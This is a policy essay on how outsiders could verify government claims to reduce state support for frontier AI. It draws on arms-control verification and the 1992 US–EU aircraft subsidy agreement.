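# Verifying reductions in state support for frontier AI development

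## What state support for frontier AI is, and why a reduction would need checking

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the large training runs that produce them. In a training run, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to build a model from vast amounts of data. Running the finished model to answer people's questions is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. Compute on this scale is expensive, and governments help developers get it in many ways.

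State support is any benefit from a public body that a developer or compute provider would not get on market terms. Examples include a grant, a loan at a lower rate than any commercial bank would offer for the same risk, and a building permit issued ahead of other applicants'. The permit is an example of favourable treatment, which is state support without a payment.

Verification means checking a claim against evidence rather than trusting the claimant. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an essay by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification tools, describes the goal as making claims about AI provable. One example is the claim that certain chips are doing only inference and not training. A claim about state support poses a different problem, because no instrument on a chip can show who paid for it or on what terms. Outside verifiers, who check the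 claim without controlling the records, would have to find that out. They could be a rival state, an international body, a researcher, a journalist or a legislator.

### What the legal definition covers

Definitions of state support usually start from trade law. Article 1 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or public body that confers a benefit. The contribution can be a direct transfer of funds (a grant, a loan, an injection of equity), a potential transfer such as a loan guarantee, revenue that the government gives up through a tax credit, or goods and services other than general infrastructure. It also counts if the government tells a private body to pay on its behalf. The summary in *4.12 Subsidies (excluding export subsidies)*, from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations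 (ASEAN), adds that a benefit is present when the contribution leaves the recipient "better off", and that the subsidy must be specific, which roughly means that it favours particular companies or industries.

This definition leaves out much of the support that matters for AI. Faster permits and export rules that hold back foreign competitors are not financial contributions. An unwritten expectation that the government would rescue a failing developer is also hard to fit within the definition. A new power line might count as general infrastructure even if one data centre uses most of the electricity, and it is doubtful whether a tax credit open to every business qualifies as support, even if data-centre builders collect most of it.

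The agreement also has a different purpose. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, written for American exporters, presents it as a remedy for companies commercially harmed by unfairly subsidised foreign products. A test of commercial harm is of little use to someone worried about the speed of frontier training. The broader notion of state support therefore keeps the WTO's idea of a benefit but drops the requirement of a financial contribution.

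### The channels

Most of the American examples below come from *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, a list of federal measures compiled by the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes them. The European example comes from the institute's 2025 analysis of the "arms race" between national AI industries.

| Channel | Example | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and other direct funding | US: proposed financial support for qualifying data-centre projects | Not stated | AI Now Institute |
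| Tax breaks | US: federal tax subsidies and credits for data-centre infrastructure | Not stated | AI Now Institute |
| Cheap loans and guarantees | US: federal backing for a loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's AI data centres | $1 billion | AI Now Institute |
| Equity | US: direct federal investment in AI companies | Not stated | AI Now Institute |
| Public purchasing | US: a drive for faster adoption of AI by government | Not stated | AI Now Institute |
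| Public compute | EU: the InvestAI plan for "gigafactories" housing 100,000 AI chips | €20 billion | AI Now Institute |
| Power and land | US: a July 2025 executive order to speed up federal permits for data centres | No payment | AI Now Institute |
| Trade protection and promotion | US: official help in selling AI chips to the Middle East, and an export programme | Not stated | AI Now Institute |

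Both amounts also need careful interpretation. The $1 billion is a loan that has to be repaid, so the relevant figure is its subsidy value, which is what the loan is worth to the recipient compared with one on market terms. If the federal backing lowered the interest rate by two percentage points (an invented figure), it would be worth about $20 million a year at the start. The €20 billion is a sum that the European Commission announced in 2025, which may differ from what is eventually spent. The AI Now Institute also records around €110 billion of investment pledges that President Macron announced for French AI in February 2025, but that total does not by itself separate public money from private.

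The absence of China and the Gulf states from the table is not evidence that they give little support. The OECD's research summary *Industrial subsidies* reports that governments disclose their subsidies only in part, if at all. It also describes how governments bypass the ordinary budget by having state banks lend to companies below market rates and state utilities sell them energy below market prices. Cities, counties and regional governments also give subsidies, such as American states' tax breaks for data centres, so a national total can miss a large share.

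### Three claims that sound alike

A government that announces an end to favours for its AI industry could mean quite different things.

A reduction could mean that support through every channel has stopped from some date onwards. One surviving loan is enough to refute this, but confirming it is far harder because a verifier has to check every channel, including unlisted ones.

A government that says it has reduced support could mean that support has fallen. Measuring a fall requires a baseline that specifies the period, the measures counted and the starting amount. Suppose that a government gave $10 billion last year, including a single $4 billion grant for one campus, and gives $6 billion this year. Support has fallen by 40%, but no policy has changed. The government's claim is true, but a rival can learn almost nothing from it about next year's support.

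A reduction could also mean that a government stops favouring domestic firms, so that foreign developers can get the same terms. Such a promise would not limit total spending. A government could double its spending on public compute and still keep the promise, provided it opened the machines to developers from any country. Purchasing rules that shut out foreign models would break the promise, even if the government had abolished every grant.

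The claim a state makes, and who can check it, also depend on whether the state is bound by an agreement. If it is, it would probably claim a stop or a fall, since the other parties would have bargained for a date or a number. Those parties would check the claim, perhaps through an international body with some right of access. A state that acts alone doesn't have to give other countries or the public access. Its own legislators can demand papers, but rival governments, researchers and journalists have to rely on what they can find. Such a state could make any of the three claims, and equal treatment may be the most tempting because it costs the state no money.

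A state-owned bank or fund can report only on its own lending and investment. It might truthfully say that it has stopped funding AI in the same month that a ministry starts funding it. Private companies may receive support indirectly. Microsoft could correctly say that it did not receive the Three Mile Island loan, but it would still benefit from the plant's electricity. A company could also claim that its support has stopped or fallen, but it cannot promise that the government treats its competitors equally. Journalists and researchers would be most likely to test a company's claims, and legislators could do so where public money is at stake.

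### The case for a cut

One reason to want less state support is the fear that frontier AI is developing too fast. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatories by its own count. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

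The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories ask only for the ability to slow this research, not for a stop or a pause, and that they disagree among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. The statement does not mention subsidies, but a government that finances data centres adds to the speed that worries the signatories. Withdrawing that finance is among the gentler ways to reduce the speed, because it does not prohibit anything.

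Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want much more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a halt to progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and report that many experts put the risk at around that level. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 exceeds it by a factor of about four.

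These limits restrict training and research directly, whereas a cut in state support is a weaker instrument that reduces the means to buy compute. Scher and colleagues think that verifying their limits is practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Because these chips are expensive, a state can also influence developers through funding, but only those who cannot raise the money elsewhere.

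The AI Now Institute reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the risk of extinction. It argues that talk of a race with China wins state support for American AI firms, shields them from regulation and makes them seem too strategically important to be allowed to fail. On this view, state support is a problem because the public carries risks for an industry it cannot then hold to account.

An older, economic objection to state support is that it changes which firms win. The OECD finds that subsidies can raise a firm's market share without necessarily making it more productive or profitable. In its database of 15 industrial sectors, including semiconductors, subsidies can explain around 22% of the gains in global market share by firms that grew between 2005 and 2023. This supports the objection, but it is at most suggestive for frontier developers, whose product and finances are little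 like those of a shipyard or a steelworks.

### The case against

The main objection to reducing state support concerns security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly because a longer lead would allow more time to manage the risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. If they are right, a cut in support could leave less room for caution later.

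Researchers disagree about how much a country would lose by slowing down alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models whose outputs they could train on (distillation) and worse algorithms to steal. Neither argument is specifically about subsidies. If public money makes little difference to American developers, cutting it would do little to shrink the American lead or to slow development in either country.

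State support can also benefit the public. The OECD accepts that subsidies can help in emergencies or where markets fail. European governments say they want AI infrastructure that does not depend on American companies, and the AI Now Institute notes that their investments still look small beside planned private investment in the United States. A rule that cut all state support equally might hurt Europe's public supercomputers more than the richest American firms.

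Governments can also attach conditions to their support. The AI Now Institute describes earlier American plans that tied government cooperation to renewable energy and security measures. A government that gives no support has less to bargain with. Developers might also leave, since the institute reports in the same analysis that OpenAI had threatened to move its business if the US government did not support it enough.

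Some public spending on AI pays for tools to restrain its development. For example, Amodo describes a start-up, Lucid Computing, that tests verification equipment against a government-funded team of attackers. The parties to an agreement to cut state support would have to decide whether such spending counts.

### Why a promise would not be enough

According to the July statement, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Governments that promise to cut state support face the same pressure. A government that keeps its promise loses ground to one that only appears to, and each knows the other faces this incentive.

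A government could easily evade a commitment to reduce support through displacement, which means moving support from a channel that outsiders watch to one they don't. For example, it could replace a grant with cheap electricity from a state utility. The grant would disappear from the budget, but the developer would be as well off as before. A national government could also claim a false reduction unknowingly, because it may not know how much support its cities and state banks are giving.

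If a government accepts Lifland and colleagues' argument that its own restraint slows its rival, it has a reason to cut support without waiting for proof of the rival's cuts. Verification would then matter somewhat less, though the legislature would still want to know whether the government's own cuts were real.

### Where US-China talks stand in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but mostly about issues other than state support. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent set out the dialogue's aims on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists an exchange of methods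 for testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account was more general, according to the Czech portal Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It covered preventing safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but not specific limits on military systems. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would be, when negotiations would start or how the guardrails would apply. The announcement was still a shift for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add any guardrails.

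None of these undertakings, as officials have described them, deals with state support, and American policy still favours expanding compute at home. In the same appearance, Trump said he would keep pushing for data centres in the United States and would penalise companies that tried to build them abroad. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit.

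The United States and China have made little progress on verification, even where they say they agree. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to define a major military action. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to secure an international AI safety "pact" within a year. Few people know what form the pact would take, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

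## What arms control shows about verifying cuts in spending

Verifiers of a promised cut can check money (what a government spends), equipment (what the money buys) or conduct (what officials do or stop doing, such as testing a missile or opening a loan programme). Disarmament negotiators have tried all three, and they got much further with equipment and conduct than with money. Their experience concerns weapons, so it applies to AI only by analogy, and parts of the analogy are weak.

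### The United Nations and military budgets

The League of Nations began a yearbook of military budget figures in 1924, hoping that openness would build confidence between states. Between 1925 and 1931, 60 states sent in reports. This history comes from a United Nations (2010) paper written with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles figures on military spending worldwide.

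A 1973 proposal before the UN General Assembly called for the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, China, France and Britain) to cut their military budgets by 10% and put part of the savings toward development aid. The cut never happened. Checking it would have required a common way of reporting military budgets, and the Assembly set out to produce one.

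In 1976, experts drew up a reporting form called the matrix. Its columns list the parts of the armed forces, such as land, naval and strategic forces. Its rows list types of spending, such as operating costs, procurement, and research and development, with separate lines for items as specific as ships and nuclear warheads. Fourteen states with different budget systems tested the form, a panel adjusted it, and in 1981 the UN began asking all its members to report every year.

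Even an honestly completed form would not have been enough to verify a 10% cut, because military prices rise at different rates in different countries. Two governments that each spend 10% less may give up quite different amounts of equipment. In the United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1983), a group of experts discussed this problem and verification in detail for the first time. They recommended price indexes to adjust for military inflation and conversion rates based on what each currency could buy, and they recognised that a verification system might be necessary. A 1985 UN report covered how to construct the indexes.

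Political agreement lagged behind the technical work. By 1986 the UN's Disarmament Commission had agreed on almost all of a set of principles for cutting military budgets. Western governments wanted open and comparable accounts before negotiating any cuts. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, refused that condition. The dispute delayed the principles until 1989, and no negotiated cuts followed.

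Talks on AI support could stall at the same point. A government that discloses its support before a deal gives away information and may get nothing in return, but if it signs first, it cannot tell whether the other side's starting figure is honest.

The UN then gave up on reducing military spending. The General Assembly's resolutions on the subject had been titled "Reduction of Military Expenditures", but since 1994 the heading has been "Objective information on military matters". The purpose became confidence-building, in which states publish figures to reassure one another without having to cut spending. The matrix did not change, although it was designed for finding savings in the largest military budgets.

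Few states filled in the UN's form for reporting military spending. According to the UN, an average of 23 reported each year in 1981–1990 and 32 in 1991–2000. The average rose to 74 for 2001–2009, after the UN ran regional workshops and added a simpler form. The number of reports has since dropped. *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) gives 64 for 2023, 57 for 2024 and 62 for 2025, about a third of the UN's membership. Of the five states that the 1973 proposal concerned, only France was on the 2025 list.

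The reports that do arrive vary in usefulness. Australia entered its whole procurement budget of about A$14.1 billion under "other", leaving the lines for aircraft, missiles and ships blank. Armenia gave a single total, to the nearest ten drams, with no breakdown. Eight states filed a nil report, which is meant for countries without military spending, including Kuwait, which has an army and an air force. The UN reproduces the replies it receives, so readers have to spot these problems themselves.

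The 2010 paper also explains how an accurate military budget can still understate military spending. A government may pay for military research out of its general science budget, buy arms with oil or mineral revenue that never enters the budget, or pay soldiers' pensions through another ministry. Spending on AI could be left out in the same ways. A science ministry could pay for a training run, a sovereign wealth fund could buy the chips, and an energy ministry could cover the electricity bill.

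Secrecy does not fully explain why many states don't report their military spending to the United Nations. The UN counted roughly 120 states that published some military spending data, but only about 74 reported to it in a typical year. Many states that did not report to the UN gave figures to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, possibly because doing so brought budgetary benefits. A reporting scheme for AI support, like the subsidy notifications that governments owe the World Trade Organization, would face the same question of what a government gains by reporting.

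UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reminded member states that the General Assembly had renewed its request for reports in December 2025. World military spending rose for the eleventh consecutive year in 2025, reaching nearly $2.9 trillion, according to AFP's *Global military spending surges on insecurity* (2026).

### Gorbachev's 14.2%

In January 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to cut his country's military budget by 14.2%. He made the pledge to the Trilateral Commission, a private group of influential Americans, Europeans and Japanese. The figure was exact, but nobody outside the Soviet government had seen the budget it referred to.

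The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency examined Moscow's pledge to cut military spending for Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* reported their finding that Moscow had not disclosed its total military spending. Moscow also had not explained whether the cut applied to spending in 1988 or to the sums planned for 1989 and 1990, or whether it would adjust the figures for inflation.

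The choice of base year alone could substantially change the size of the promised cut. The agencies thought Soviet military spending was growing by about 3% a year. If the Soviets planned to continue that growth, a 14.2% cut from the planned figure for 1990 would leave spending only about 9% below the 1988 level.

The missing total was just as much of a problem. The agencies estimated the budget at 110 to 125 billion roubles. A 14.2% cut would be 16 to 18 billion roubles, barely more than the 15 billion rouble range of their estimate. That comparison slightly exaggerates the difficulty, because an analyst who overestimates by the same proportion every year will still get the percentage change right, although the analyst has to know that the error is constant.

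Gorbachev had also announced cuts that outsiders could see. A month before the pledge, he told the UN that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops, 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 aircraft. The CIA and DIA calculated that these reductions, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the scrapping of medium-range missiles would account for less than half of the promised savings. Much of the rest would probably have to come from weapons research, and the agencies knew of no real way to monitor a cut there. They concluded that it might be impossible to tell whether Gorbachev had kept his pledge.

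This is a discouraging precedent for AI because frontier development is largely research. Training runs need a great deal of hardware, which outsiders have some chance of detecting, but public spending on researchers' salaries or better algorithms would be about as hard to observe as the work of a Soviet design bureau was.

### How the CIA priced the Soviet armed forces

The Soviet government published a single annual figure for "defence", which almost nobody in the West accepted as the true total, so the CIA made its own estimates. Becker (1980), in *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure*, described the agency's method to a congressional subcommittee. This "building-block" method, also called direct costing, relied on Soviet statistics only for research and development.

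Analysts first counted what the Soviet armed forces had and did, including tanks, missiles, ships, soldiers, new equipment and maintenance. They then multiplied each quantity by a price and added up the results. They used the rouble price where they knew it. Otherwise, they worked out what the item would cost to make in the United States and converted the dollars into roubles, using ratios from goods whose price they knew in both currencies.

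Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, gives the example of the T-72 tank. Analysts listed its components, priced each one in the United States and added the wages that American workers would earn for building it. According to Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, the agency's research on conversion ratios even involved buying Soviet goods and having American manufacturers appraise them.

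Prices were the weak part of the CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending. In 1976 the agency raised its estimate for 1975 from 34 billion roubles to between 55 billion and 60 billion, measured in 1970 prices, and its estimate of defence's share of Soviet national output from less than 8% to 11–13%. About 90% of the increase came from a better understanding of prices and costs, and very little from the discovery of more weapons. Becker pointed out that satellite photographs cannot show prices or the inside of a factory.

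The second error is more worrying for anyone trying to verify a reduction, because this time the CIA missed a slowdown. Soviet spending on new weapons stopped growing around 1975, and total military spending grew more slowly. The agency kept reporting growth of 4–5% a year for years afterwards. In 1981 a study that drew on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to keep rising to pay for the programmes under way. A second look in 1982 revealed the slowdown, and the agency announced it in 1983. A later report moved the start of the slowdown from 1976 back to 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

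Noren, who co-wrote a book on the history of the estimates, says that senior people in the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted the correction because President Reagan's military build-up was gathering pace. Analysts also could not establish why the growth had stopped. They suggested production delays, transport bottlenecks and shortages of raw materials, and perhaps a deliberate decision. A draft paper that favoured a planned slowdown as the explanation was never published. A verifier might likewise correctly find that state support for AI has fallen, but not know whether the government chose to cut it or ran short of chips.

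Comparisons between countries also depended on the currency used. Soviet military activity between 1973 and 1987 exceeded American activity by 21% when measured in dollars, but by only 7% in roubles. Both figures can be right, because each country tends to use more of what is cheap at home. A large conscript army, for example, looks very expensive at American wages. A comparison of American and Chinese support for AI would have the same problem with electricity, land and engineers' pay.

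Analysts still use these methods and still disagree about the results. Beaver, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reports estimates of China's military budget ranging from SIPRI's $290 billion to an internal US government figure of about $700 billion. He expects direct costing to be easier to apply to China than it was to the Soviet Union, because China's economy is much more closely tied to world markets. Those ties should also help in costing AI development, at least for chips that companies buy on the open market.

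### Counting missiles and accounting for plutonium

Paul Nitze, who advised almost every American president from Franklin Roosevelt onwards, doubted that the CIA's Soviet budget figures had mattered much. He told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the United States had counted Soviet missiles and tanks by satellite and responded to those. The main nuclear treaties of the period also limited military hardware rather than spending.

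The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many it had and where they were. Inspectors visited the sites and, by 1991, had watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. Each side could also station inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The total ban made the inspectors' task easier because a single banned missile proved a violation, and nobody had to agree on a total or a price.

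The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, allowed each side up to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Warheads were hard to count because they sit inside the missile, so negotiators assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could calculate the warheads by counting missiles. The two sides also agreed not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites, and, with few exceptions, not to encrypt the signals from missile tests.

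Counting objects required governments to let foreign inspectors into military sites, which the Soviet Union had refused to do for decades. The treaties also covered only the objects they defined. The INF Treaty did not restrict missiles launched from ships or aircraft, so either country could legally spend the money it saved on those, an example of displacement.

Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert uranium and plutonium from civilian use to weapons. These materials are harder to count than missiles. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) covers 24 of the agency's tools and possible AI equivalents of each. One central tool is the physical inventory listing, in which a facility itemises all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors compare these listings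 with their own measurements.

The nuclear material at a plant at the start of a period, plus what arrives, minus what leaves, should equal the material there at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90. If inspectors find only 88, the plant has to account for the other two.

Besides using the sum, the IAEA compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and with outside information such as trade data, scientific papers and news reports. A false declaration then has to agree with sources the state does not control. Krawec considers an open database of such information on AI highly feasible, since researchers could build one without permission. She considers mandatory hardware inventories for data centres much less feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

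Her AI equivalents cover models and hardware, not money, and it is doubtful that the balancing method could be applied to state support. Plutonium that leaves one place has to be somewhere else. Grants can be tracked in the same way, since a ministry's payment should show up in the developer's accounts. But a loan guarantee or a tax credit can help a developer without any payment from the government. An auditor could balance every account and find no trace of the guarantee's value.

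### Detecting a violation in time

No verification system catches every violation, so negotiators needed a way to decide how much verification was enough. The American standard was "effective verification". Nitze gave its best-known definition when the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988. He said the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

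The IAEA similarly treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon.

Under effective verification, a rival could ignore violations too small to make a noticeable difference to frontier training. One leftover grant to a university laboratory might be small enough, even though it would refute a claim that all state support had stopped. This makes the task more manageable, but somebody has to decide in advance how much support would matter. Military planners could at least relate numbers of missiles to targets, but nobody has an accepted method for relating a billion dollars of subsidy to progress in frontier AI. There is also the political objection, often raised by critics of arms control, that a small deliberate violation may be worth knowing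 about because of what it suggests about the government's intentions.

For verification to be timely, the time needed to detect a violation plus the time needed to respond must be shorter than the time before the violator gains an advantage. As an invented example, suppose that building a secretly subsidised data centre and using it to produce a better model takes 18 months, and that a rival would need 12 months to restore its own programme. The verifier then has less than six months to detect the violation. The CIA took about seven years to discover the Soviet slowdown. That would be far too slow against a rival that could catch up within the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated.

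A large data centre takes time to build and is hard to hide, so its construction gives some warning. There is no such warning if a government pays for time in an existing data centre. The developer could start training almost at once, and the building would look no different from above.

### Which parts of AI support resemble missiles

| Form of support | Closest comparison | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, cheap loans and tax credits | Military budgets | Governments can rename them or move them between ministries, and their value depends on disputed prices |
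| Funding for researchers and algorithms | Soviet weapons research | It leaves few physical traces |
| New data centres and power plants | Missiles and their bases | They are large, few in number and slow to build |
| AI chips | Nuclear material | Inspectors could count them and compare the total with declarations, but owners can move them |
| Permits and purchasing rules | Limits on missile tests | They are official acts, and many of them are public |
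| An expected rescue | None | Nothing happens until a developer fails |

A banned missile violated the INF Treaty regardless of who had paid for it, but a data centre is evidence of state support only if the state helped to pay for it. In the United States, private investors might have built the same data centre without state support. If private lenders replace government funding, the number of chips stays the same even though the government has kept its promise. The number could also fall for commercial reasons while subsidies rise. Methods for locating chips and data centres can therefore establish how much compute a country has, but not, by themselves, who financed it.

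A verifier could try to close this gap with the CIA's method, by pricing all the new compute in a country and subtracting the private finance that companies disclose. The remainder might be state support. If the compute costs $20 billion and the private finance is $18 billion, the remainder is $2 billion. But if each figure could be wrong by 10%, the true remainder might be anything from zero to $5.8 billion. The method could therefore expose a very large hidden subsidy but would be poor at measuring a modest cut. It has an advantage over the Soviet case, because many AI chips have a market price and listed companies publish audited accounts.

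START counted each missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, and a similar rule may be useful here. The parties could agree to count each new data centre on public land, or with a state-backed power supply, as receiving a fixed amount of support. The figure would be crude, and some developers would object that they had received less. But inspectors could check the count by establishing a few facts about each site, and neither government would have to accept the other's estimate of what each benefit was worth.

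## Stating a reduction so that it can be checked

If a government promises to halve its support for frontier AI, outsiders can't check the promise until they know which public bodies it covers, which companies and activities count, what the baseline year is, and how to value a cheap loan. Gorbachev had settled almost none of this when he announced his 14.2% cut. The United States and the European Community (now the European Union, or EU) settled much of it in 1992, when they agreed to limit support for one advanced industry, large civil aircraft, but they still disagreed about whether they were complying.

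### The 1992 aircraft agreement

In the early 1990s Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and the European consortium Airbus supplied about 90% of the large airliners delivered outside the former Soviet Union. European governments lent Airbus much of the money it needed to develop its aircraft. The American government paid for military and space research that, in the European view, also helped Boeing and McDonnell Douglas build airliners.

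*European Union Agreement On Trade In Large Civil Aircraft*, published by the US Commerce Department's Enforcement and Compliance unit, gives the agreement's full text. The agreement deals separately with direct support, which goes to a particular aircraft or its maker, and indirect support, which is mainly government research that happens to make an airliner cheaper to develop or build.

The parties banned new direct support for production and capped direct support for development at 33% of an aircraft's total development cost. An American study had put earlier support for Airbus at about 75% of development costs, according to GAO's *International Trade* (1994), a review by the US Congress's audit office. Under the new rules, governments had to provide development support as loans, which the manufacturer had to repay within 17 years. The interest rate on the first 25 percentage points could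 be no lower than the government's own cost of borrowing, and the rate on the other 8 had to be at least one percentage point above that.

In any year, the "identifiable benefits" of indirect support could not exceed 3% of the industry's turnover from civil aircraft, or 4% of any one firm's. Based on 1992 sales, the 3% limit was about $700 million for the United States and $180 million for the EU.

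When governments committed money to a new aircraft, they also had to tell the other side the amount, the share of the estimated cost it covered, the return they expected, the repayment period and the number of planes in the sales forecast. Every year they had to report payments, repayments, research projects and indirect benefits, and officials were to meet at least twice a year. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the disclosures would let outsiders tell if anyone was violating the agreement. But either government could mark unpublished information as confidential, so that only the other government could see it, and either could withhold anything related to its essential security interests.

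In the first reports, in 1993, the EU estimated American indirect support at 4.4% to 5.8% of turnover, well over the limit, while the United States reported none.

The two sides had used different methods. The EU added up American budgets for aeronautics research and counted the whole sum as a benefit. The US Commerce Department asked Boeing and McDonnell Douglas to identify savings on their existing aircraft from government research carried out since the agreement began, excluding research whose results were public. The companies found no savings. This did not surprise American officials, since research usually takes years to pay off. The EU objected that the companies were assessing themselves, that the method left out aircraft still being planned, and that even research that leads nowhere can save a company from a costly mistake.

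The phrase "identifiable benefits" could support either method, and some of the people involved had wanted this ambiguity. A Commerce Department official told GAO that one intention had been "to be vague". An Airbus official said parts of the European industry hoped to receive more indirect support themselves. The parties could hold consultations, but no panel or court could choose between the methods. Flight International later wrote that the agreement had two flaws from the outset, the loose definition and the lack of enforcement.

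The dispute lasted as long as the agreement did. The European Commission (2004) put American indirect support at 11.9% of turnover in the 2003 fiscal year, about four times the limit. It also claimed that every European loan had complied with the agreement and that the United States did not contest this.

The United States complained that the European governments could comply with the agreement without ever reducing their support. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) argued in *U.S. Files WTO Case Against EU Over Unfair Airbus Subsidies* that an agreement meant to reduce subsidies progressively had become an excuse to continue them. The agreement's preamble mentioned progressive reduction, but no article lowered the 33% cap over time, so the permitted loan grew with the cost of the aircraft. By September 2004 Airbus's chief executive was indicating that the company would seek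 aid under the agreement for its next aircraft, the A350, according to USTR's *Recent Chronology in the Airbus WTO Case* (2004). The United States ended the agreement on 6 October 2004 and took the matter to the WTO, where the two sides litigated for 17 years.

### Whose support, for whom and for what

The aircraft agreement covered support from "any public body within the territory of a Party". This wording is a sensible starting point for AI because it includes regional governments. In 2004 the European Commission counted $3.2 billion in planned support from Washington State for Boeing's 7E7, roughly as much as European governments were lending Airbus for the A380.

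A commitment to reduce state support needs to mention state banks explicitly, as a current dispute shows. On 29 June 2026 the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced a €3 billion loan package for Airbus, its largest ever to a company. Boeing asked the US government to find out the terms, and the bank replied that this was a normal loan that bears interest, according to NTV's *ABD devreye girebilir* (2026), a Turkish account of Reuters' reporting. A loan can bear interest and still be cheaper than a commercial one, so the reply doesn't settle the dispute. Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, reported in late October that the top US trade official had pressed the EU to disclose more. A commitment on AI could prevent such disputes by requiring disclosure of every loan's interest rate, collateral and repayment dates.

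The armed forces are harder to include. In Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament, a British minister said that the aircraft limits covered benefits to civil aircraft even if the money had originally gone to military projects. But the EU could not fully assess the Pentagon's aeronautics research, and warned that its estimate was probably too low as a result. If an AI commitment exempted defence ministries, a government could move its support there. It is probably better to include them and report defence on a separate line, because the defence figure would be the least reliable in the report and would make a combined total less reliable.

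If the terms of a reduction name only AI developers as recipients, they could also miss support that reaches the developers through other companies. In 1992 Crédit Lyonnais, a bank that the French state controlled, bought 20% of Aérospatiale, one of the companies that owned Airbus and built parts for it. The US State Department valued the investment at about $275 million. The aircraft agreement largely excluded equity, and an Airbus official argued that a similar investment planned for 1994 wouldn't help Airbus, because Airbus paid Aérospatiale fixed prices for its parts. GAO pointed out that those prices might be unprofitable for Aérospatiale, which would then need state capital from time to time to keep operating. The official disagreed. A cloud company could support an AI developer in the same way, by selling it compute at a loss while the state covers the loss with new capital.

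The activities need a definition too. For aircraft, the parties agreed on a list of what counted as development, from wind-tunnel tests to prototypes. An equivalent list for frontier AI might include data preparation, trial runs, the main training run, later rounds of training and researchers' salaries.

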